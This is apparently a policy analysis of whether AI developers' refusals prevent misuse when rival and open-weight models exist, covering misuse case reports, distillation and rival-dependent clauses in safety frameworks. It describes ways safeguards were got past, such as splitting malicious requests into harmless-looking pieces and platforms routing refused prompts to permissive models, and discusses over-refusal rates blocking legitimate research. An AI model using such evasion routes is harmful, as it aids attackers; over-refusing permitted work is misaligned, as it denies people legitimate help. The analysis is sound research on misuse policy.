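Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 10% of everyone else's. It would block about 10,500 legitimate requests for every one from an attacker. If the developer cut false alarms by 85% without missing more attackers, that number would fall to about 1,600.

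Anthropic reported a similar reduction for Claude Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because, it said, Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities that they "could not find anywhere else". Testing this claim about counterfactual uplift would require comparing Fable 5 with rivals' models. The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model, Opus 5, so users still got some help. A test that counts only refusals might record Opus 5's reply as an answer, although it could be much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier reduced these switches to Opus 5 by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, which left the model unusable for professional biology research.

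Refusing more prompts doesn't always make a model safer. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions at telling benign prompts from dual-use ones, and it was no better at catching the dual-use ones. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by 28 points, while the number of harmless prompts it answered barely changed. Company A might therefore be able to reduce the burden on scientists by improving its classifier, without lowering its safeguards to a rival's level.

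Trusted access is meant for scientists whose work the safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with safeguards that allow more biology. If it works, the public version can stay strict while hindering research less. But verifying someone's identity is easier to do reliably than verifying their intentions. The people Anthropic reported blocking over possible biological weapons work were scientists, so a developer that relaxes refusals for verified users still has to monitor what they do.

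## Whether refused users succeed elsewhere

A refusal prevents harm only if the refused user doesn't get the same help from another model. The earlier calculation assumed, for illustration, that 70% of attackers would keep trying until a model helped. AI companies' accounts of real misuse include people who switched models and people who didn't, but too few of either to measure the actual percentage.

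In October 2025, Williams and colleagues set out the conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's without adding to misuse risk. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Much of the relevant evidence has appeared since then.

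### Knowing which model will help

An attacker may not know that a rival's model would help, since companies don't always publish what their models can do. If a better-known company relaxes its rules, its model may be the first helpful one the attacker finds.

Some users compare safeguards closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attempt by Zhipu, the Chinese developer also called Z.ai, to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable because its safeguards were spoiling the results. They moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, and Anthropic says they moved because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. But Zhipu builds AI models, so its staff are much better at judging safeguards than most criminals.

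Other people don't need to know, because an intermediary chooses the model for them. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. A later version had an automatic check that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. A scientist using the platform might never have learned that Claude would have refused. (Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.)

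People can also be wrong about which model they are using. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" but routed customers to a different model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. Anyone who tested Kimi as a substitute for Claude in that period might have received Claude's answers.

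The sellers of Xanthorox, a criminal service, advertised it as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed, along with open-source tools. Tighter safeguards at the companies supplying those models would have weakened Xanthorox too, so a company would have been wrong to count it as an alternative beyond its control.

### How easily people switch

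Price is unlikely to stop many people from switching. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts don't help with a step a model can't do at all. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Claude model.

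Williams and colleagues expect switching from a closed model to an open-weight one to be harder than other switches, because users need suitable computers and some skill to run a model themselves. Hosted versions remove most of that difficulty, but the host can see what the user is doing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of a user continuing a project after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal had delayed the operators by two weeks at most. The user's other reports described teams running open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their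 own machines, but OpenAI doesn't know whether they used one for this campaign.

The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. Campaigns that did use ChatGPT have failed just as badly, so the low reach shouldn't be credited to the refusal. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two such campaigns, both probably run from China, whose posts mostly got little or no response.

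The operators of those two campaigns used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in China, although they could have used capable Chinese models without a VPN. OpenAI couldn't determine why. The operators may have found that ChatGPT wrote better English, in which case the Chinese models weren't perfect substitutes even for writing short social media posts.

In a case with much higher stakes, a bird flu researcher outside the US also stayed with one company's models. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and much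 less than a stronger model could have given.

If the researcher used no other company's models, Anthropic's refusals prevented a good deal of uplift, even though rivals sold stronger models than Haiku. But Anthropic could see only the researcher's activity on Claude. The researcher was hiding their location and identity, and could easily have had an account with another company.

Many banned users return to the same company. The operator of the virology platform regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed every time. That criminal evidently thought the unreleased model was better than those already on sale.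 For the others, opening a new account may have been easier than learning to use a different model.

Refused users also often rephrase the request. Claude turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work into small pieces that looked harmless. In the earlier formula, such rephrasing raises Claude's leak rate but does not affect the share of people who switch.

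A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's engineering work with Claude, but the finished system kept working because it ran on local models. Refusing the design work at the start might have been more effective, unless another model could have done the engineering.

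### Using several models together

Research has found that attackers can get more from a combination of models than from any one of them. It is harder to establish whether real attackers benefit in this way, although many use several models. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding such users. An influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models. A Chinese-speaking phishing group used ChatGPT to research further automation with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group went ahead.

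The most detailed example is a network of more than 20 fraudulent dating apps run by a studio in China. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented personas in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for paid workers to send and rated the attractiveness of faces. An image-editing model produced the profile pictures.

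Claude couldn't generate images, so the studio gained something by combining it with an image model. The reply suggestions are weaker evidence of such a gain, because Claude could presumably have written them too and the studio may just have wanted something cheaper. The case also doesn't show that the scheme depended on Claude, since other chat models could probably have played the invented people. When a scheme needs several kinds of model, the company whose model is hardest to replace can prevent the most harm by refusing. If four companies sold a good enough chat model and only one sold a good enough image editor, a refusal by the image company would do more than a refusal by any one chat company.

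Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found, so that they could act against the studio's use of their models as well.

### What each company can't see

When company A refuses a user who then stops using their account, A can't tell whether they gave up, moved to company B, or downloaded an open-weight model. Suppose that out of 100 refused users, 50 give up, 25 move to B, 15 run an open-weight model, and 10 return to A under a new name. A might recognise some of the 10. B might catch some of the 25, but it wouldn't know that A had refused them. No company would see the 15 who run an open-weight model.

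The published cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse. A company also usually learns that someone has switched only if that person keeps using its model for something else. OpenAI found out that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back to have a report edited. Anthropic learned how the virology platform rerouted prompts partly because the developer had Claude write much of the code. Someone who leaves completely provides no such evidence, whether they switch to another model or abandon the project. So these reports show that some people switch, but not what fraction do, and the lack of clear cases of people giving up doesn't mean that giving up is rare.

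Investigators who start from the victims can find cases that AI companies don't report. Fortune (2026) describes a Reuters story about Russian-speaking criminals who used the coding assistant Cursor to hack seven companies, including a Belgian chemical company. The story was based on data from the firm Gambit Security. However, that evidence doesn't show whether another company's model had refused the criminals first.

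AI companies could learn more by comparing their lists of banned users. They already do this occasionally. OpenAI warned Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found a political campaign in Kenya that was using Claude. An Anthropic report also helped OpenAI connect an influence operation on Claude with an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

A systematic comparison could produce a rough estimate of the share of banned groups that switch. If A bans 200 groups and B later finds 30 of them on its own service, at least 15% have used both. If B catches only half of the misuse on its service, the true share is closer to 30%. B would have to check when each account was opened, because some groups might have used both companies' models from the start. The estimate would still leave out groups that went to a third company or to an open-weight model.

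To estimate how often refused users succeed elsewhere, researchers could give volunteers a harmless task that the first model is set up to refuse, let them use any other tool, and count how many finish. Paid volunteers might give up sooner than a determined attacker or persist longer than a casual one, but the experiment would at least show how hard it is to find a replacement for the first model.

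### Open-weight models and the value of a delay

Even if every closed lab refused, an attacker could use the best open-weight model, whose refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. How much closed labs can still prevent by refusing therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

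AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack described earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5.

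| Comparison | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tests, models released January–September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Up to 7 months |
| General benchmarks with public questions, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| General benchmarks with private questions, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks covering a range of abilities. The gap between the two rows suggests that some developers' training data included the public questions or very similar ones. If so, lags measured on public tests are too short.

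All these figures describe gaps that open-weight models have already closed, so they don't show how long those models will take to match today's best closed ones. AISI warns against assuming that the next open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

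A delay of a few months prevents some attacks even if defenders do nothing with the time. Suppose a new hacking ability would let attackers carry out ten more successful attacks a month. Keeping it from them for five months would prevent 50 attacks. If defenders also fixed half of the remaining weaknesses every two months, only 18% would be left when the delay ended, and the ability would add about two attacks a month rather than ten. After an eight-month delay, 6% would be left, so shortening the delay from eight months to five would leave attackers with almost three times as many weaknesses to exploit.

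Real defenders are often slower than this, especially where they can't easily update old equipment. They also need to know what to fix, which is why AISI's argument for using the delay assumes that defenders have access to the strongest closed models while attackers don't. A delay of a few months would help less in biology, because developing and producing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

One lab's refusals may not produce the whole delay. If B's model is two months behind A's and B refuses nothing, A's refusals delay people who are willing to switch by two months at most. The delay lasts until an equally capable open-weight model arrives only if B and C refuse as well. In the earlier example, the last lab to restrict cut the share of attackers who got help by 53 points, but that gain is therefore temporary for any particular ability. As long as the closed labs keep moving ahead, though,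 each new ability brings a new delay.

### When a lab's own release creates the substitute

A's decisions can affect B's model and the open-weight models, because developers can train their models on the outputs of A's model. The discussion so far has assumed that these other models would exist whatever A did. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to imitate the answers. This technique is standard and often legitimate, but some developers use it secretly and against the teacher's terms of use.

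Anthropic says it has stopped secret distillation of Claude by seven Chinese labs since February 2026. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' abilities.

Refusing dangerous requests doesn't fully solve this problem. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The student picks up general reasoning, which is useful for almost everything, but not the teacher's safeguards.

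Suppose an open-weight model as capable as A's would have appeared after ten months without any help from A, but appears after six because its developer trained it on A's answers. Any extra harm that people do with this unprotected model in those four additional months is part of the marginal risk of A's release, even if A's own model refuses every harmful request. A company that compares its model only with those already on sale would miss this harm.

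Nobody outside these labs knows how large the effect is. The number of exchanges reflects a lab's effort, not how much its model improved. Anthropic gives no figure for how much more dangerous a student model becomes, and it has a commercial interest in stopping these labs because it competes with them. It names the makers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro among them, but the campaigns it dates to June and July came too late to explain V4-Pro's results and probably too late to explain GLM-5.2's.

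Distillers, like other refused users, look for another route when they are blocked. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Zhipu, as described above, turned partly to another US company. A single lab that makes its model harder to copy may therefore protect its own lead without delaying the substitute much.

### Drug chemicals and synthetic DNA

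Governments have long restricted the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, knowing that producers will look for other suppliers. In 1995, US authorities shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the results in California. The price of the drug tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%.

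Then the producers adapted. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within 18 months. If admissions recovered at a steady rate over those 18 months, the shutdown still prevented as many admissions as would normally occur in about four and a half months.

An AI lab that acts alone should expect a smaller and shorter effect. The authorities removed a large part of the supply at once, and the producers had to find new sources of a bulky physical product. A user refused by one AI company can open an account with another in minutes. A closer parallel would be several leading labs restricting their models at the same time, with open-weight models gradually filling the gap.

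The market for synthetic DNA looks more like the market for AI models. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, but others don't, so a buyer refused by one company can try another. The checks can also fail. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

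That is a leak rate of about 95%. The test didn't measure switching, because hardly any supplier gave the buyers a reason to switch. When checks are this weak, suppliers that don't check at all make little difference, and a supplier that blamed them for the risk would be overlooking its own failures. If the checks worked well, the suppliers without them would matter much more. A buyer could also order different fragments from different companies and join them, so that no single company saw enough to recognise the virus.

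## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Some AI companies have written rules that account for competitors with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to how their models compared with competitors'. Such a rule could let a company weaken its safeguards because another company's are weaker.

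Some companies consider rivals when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. Others decide that first and consider rivals only when choosing the protection. Companies in the second group will have to explain why they are giving less protection to a model they have already called dangerous, an explanation the first group doesn't need to give if the model never counted as dangerous.

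### Rivals in the definition of danger

Meta's February 2025 framework is the clearest example. A model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model, which Meta calls "uniquely enabling" the scenario. This is the but-for test that courts sometimes abandon, and it fails in the same way. If Meta and a competitor had equally capable models and either was enough for an attack, removing either one alone wouldn't prevent the attack, so neither would be critical. If Meta had developed its model first, that model would have been critical until the competitor caught up, and would then have stopped being critical even though it hadn't changed.

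Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also suggest that Meta may release some models below the critical threshold with weaker safeguards, because it weighs benefits as well as risks for those models, and that companies that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken their own safeguards.

Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools and information already available, including current open-weight models. Amazon applies its "material uplift" test, quoted earlier, to cyberattacks as well as to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under both wordings, a rival's closed model could count as already available.

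OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for biology instead. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. In the earlier invented trial, A's model would add close to 52 points over the 2021 tools, though it added only one point over the best closed rival. A couldn't get below OpenAI's threshold by citing its rival's model, but it might get below Meta's that way.

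### OpenAI's clause on weaker rivals

OpenAI takes rivals into account at the next stage. Its framework includes a clause for the case where another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and doesn't protect it comparably. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three further conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
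- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay more protective keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than its worst rival's, but still lets OpenAI weaken them a lot. In the earlier calculation, 70% of attackers switched models, and a strict lab's model leaked 10% of the time while a lax lab's leaked 90% of the time. Suppose B is lax while A and C are strict. A could let its leak rate rise to 80% and still be more protective than B. The share of attackers who get help would rise from 75.3% to 86.7%, or 114 more attackers in every thousand. If C then did the same, the share would reach 94.7%.

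B's laxness caused most of the increase in this example, having already raised the share from 22.0% to 75.3%. In that sense, OpenAI can say that a careless rival limits what OpenAI's own safeguards achieve. But the further increase of 11.4 points isn't negligible, and OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether it was "meaningful".

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. Unlike the clause, this review doesn't require OpenAI to announce an adjustment, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

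It is unclear how long the clause will last. In May 2026, OpenAI set out how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no clause on rivals. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The framework also covers much smaller harms, starting at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A change that met the conditions of the rivals clause would therefore still have to meet the framework's limit on remaining risk.

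OpenAI said that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document. Then, in August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In September, it was still applying the framework's thresholds to Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a separate framework for structured arguments about the risks of training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections for research, internal use and release. It is not yet clear whether the revised Preparedness Framework will keep the clause on rivals.

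### Google DeepMind's changing wording

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, didn't mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept narrower statements that some measures have much less social value unless the whole field applies them, and that it might lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

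Security here means protecting the weights from theft, so this second remark is about thieves rather than refused customers. The same logic applies, because a thief gains little by stealing Google's model if an equally good one is easier to steal elsewhere.

### Anthropic's exception, 2023 to 2025

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. One example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, if AI could help to stop it.

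In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It now applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

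OpenAI's clause, written six months later, is stricter in two ways. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic could have relied on a forecast. Anthropic's clause also set no minimum level of safeguards, so in principle Anthropic could have lowered its own to the rival's level or below.

The 2024 exception stayed in force until February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it was in a footnote and made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still took the policy as a firm promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't make its models safe enough.

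### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Version 3 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic has since made four smaller revisions. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the old policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

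| A model that could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
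| sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of its successors | Publish its assessment of the models, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models won't make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| fully automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and published reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

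Anthropic's new policy is firmer on biological refusals than the old one. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers, controls on trusted users' exemptions and continual testing for jailbreaks. Under the 2024 footnote, a rival's laxness could have been a reason to drop these protections, but it no longer is. Anthropic makes no equivalent promise about cyberattacks, which are not among the policy's thresholds.

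The policy is weaker for protections that don't exist yet. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and commits to going further only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic has to match its rivals

An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors.

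| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
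| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. The first two commitments don't apply below that threshold, so they would have no effect on an ordinary dispute over refusals. The third could affect one, because if a competitor found a cheap way to make biological classifiers much harder to defeat, Anthropic would have to seriously try to match it.

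The first commitment also lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed a year to make its argument, it would be committed to waiting at most four months.

The first two situations leave a large gap between them, because the second requires *every* relevant competitor to be careful. Suppose A is Anthropic, B is careful and C isn't. A has no lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither commitment to delay applies, even if B would have followed A's example.

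Uncertainty about rivals also has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI needs rigorous evidence about a rival before it can relax its safeguards, so it keeps them when it doesn't know. Anthropic has to do more only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it has no extra duty when it doesn't know. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgment. In April, it added that it might also consider pausing in other cases.

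### What Anthropic must do if it argues from marginal risk

Anthropic can still defend a decision by pointing to other companies' models, but it then has to disclose more. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The extra requirements apply if it finds that the industry-wide risk is high in absolute terms and relies partly on the argument that its own contribution is relatively low. The report must then explain:

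- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected the decision;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models on sale or developing better ones;
- what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. This is a real obstacle, although the company presumably judges for itself whether the role was major.

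Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, so in effect it promises to report both figures at issue in the dispute over baselines. But its definition of a marginal argument refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and a closed rival can usually avoid posing a risk by refusing the same requests or withdrawing the model. Read strictly, the definition would exclude most of the help people get from closed models. Anthropic probably means risks that Anthropic itself cannot prevent.

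### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a personal account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped develop the original idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He denies that voluntary pauses were ever a core goal, and says the aims were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's first post on such policies had already suggested an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. A company using it would have had to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

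Karnofsky says the policy pushed Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak. This took cooperation from many teams, including those that ran the production systems and those that handled complaints about false alarms. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and the old policy seemed to require the next level of protection, against state-backed attackers, by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't take effect. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would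 trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

Karnofsky's argument against a unilateral pause depends on what he calls a "grey zone", in which a company can't show that the risk is low but nobody can show that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects such periods to be long, and thinks that a company that paused during one would seem to be raising a false alarm. He allows that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to warn people of the danger.

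In its policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint is worthwhile only if others join in. But Karnofsky doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would match a slowdown by Anthropic. A conditional promise could help to bring about a wider slowdown if there is some chance that others would follow, as in Parfit's "flat valley", but with almost no chance of that, the commitment to match careful competitors is unlikely ever to apply.

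### Critics of the change, and GovAI's verdict

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that anyone who had believed in the policy should feel betrayed, and that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter there asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

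Anthropic had described the old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he concedes that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The warning is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but a weaker one against the charge that it let people rely on a promise it knew to be conditional.

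The claim that careful developers need to keep up also depends on their staying careful. If a developer moves as fast as its careless rivals and protects its models no better, having it at the front has no obvious benefit. Anthropic can answer that it is keeping its current protections and funding safety research, but the argument holds only while it continues to do both.

Williams and Freund, who had criticised comparisons with rivals in the 2025 GovAI brief, reacted badly to the rewrite at first but later accepted much of it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception when it would otherwise have to pause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and disclose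 more. They preferred the third option because they thought it was better for a company to admit its limits than to keep a promise it wouldn't act on.

Williams and Freund also think that losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since a report admitting the danger would attract less attention than a broken promise. They worry that other companies might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything more, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest easy promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability. And if collective action is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it does.

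### Three findings a company needs before it relaxes

Williams and colleagues break the decision to relax safeguards into three steps, each of which can go wrong.

First, the company has to establish that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold. This is hard even for a company's own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it errs, it will probably overestimate the rival's model.

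Next, the company has to find that the rival's safeguards aren't equivalent. The risk is that it underestimates them, because rivals keep some safeguards secret and testing a model's behaviour won't reveal all of them. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably measure even their own safeguards, and the classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 supports that doubt.

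Finally, the company has to find that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. To show this, it needs to define "meaningfully", decide which safeguards to relax and by how much, and check how attackers would respond, including whether they would know about the rival's model and could easily switch to it.

The earlier formula shows how much these errors can matter. In each row of the table, A believes that B's model is as capable as its own but badly protected, and A lets its own leak rate rise from 10% to 80%. C's model is capable and strictly protected in every row.

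| What is true of B | Attackers helped before | Attackers helped after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, leaks 90% of the time | 75.3% | 86.7% | 11.4 points |
| Capable model, leaks only 10% of the time | 22.0% | 68.7% | 46.7 points |
| Leaks 90% of the time, but the model can't do the task | 15.3% | 66.4% | 51.1 points |

Relaxing A's safeguards adds 11.4 points if A is right about B's safeguards and capability, and more than four times as much if A is wrong about either. B and C could also then cite A as a careless rival to justify relaxing their own safeguards.

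A company could easily make at least one such mistake. If it has an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of getting all three right. The errors may well be correlated, because a company under commercial pressure has a motive both to overrate its rival's model and to underrate its rival's safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks don't explain how companies carry out these steps. Tests by AISI and outside groups have since made the first two steps easier, at least for the models and topics they cover.

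### Whether any company has used such a clause

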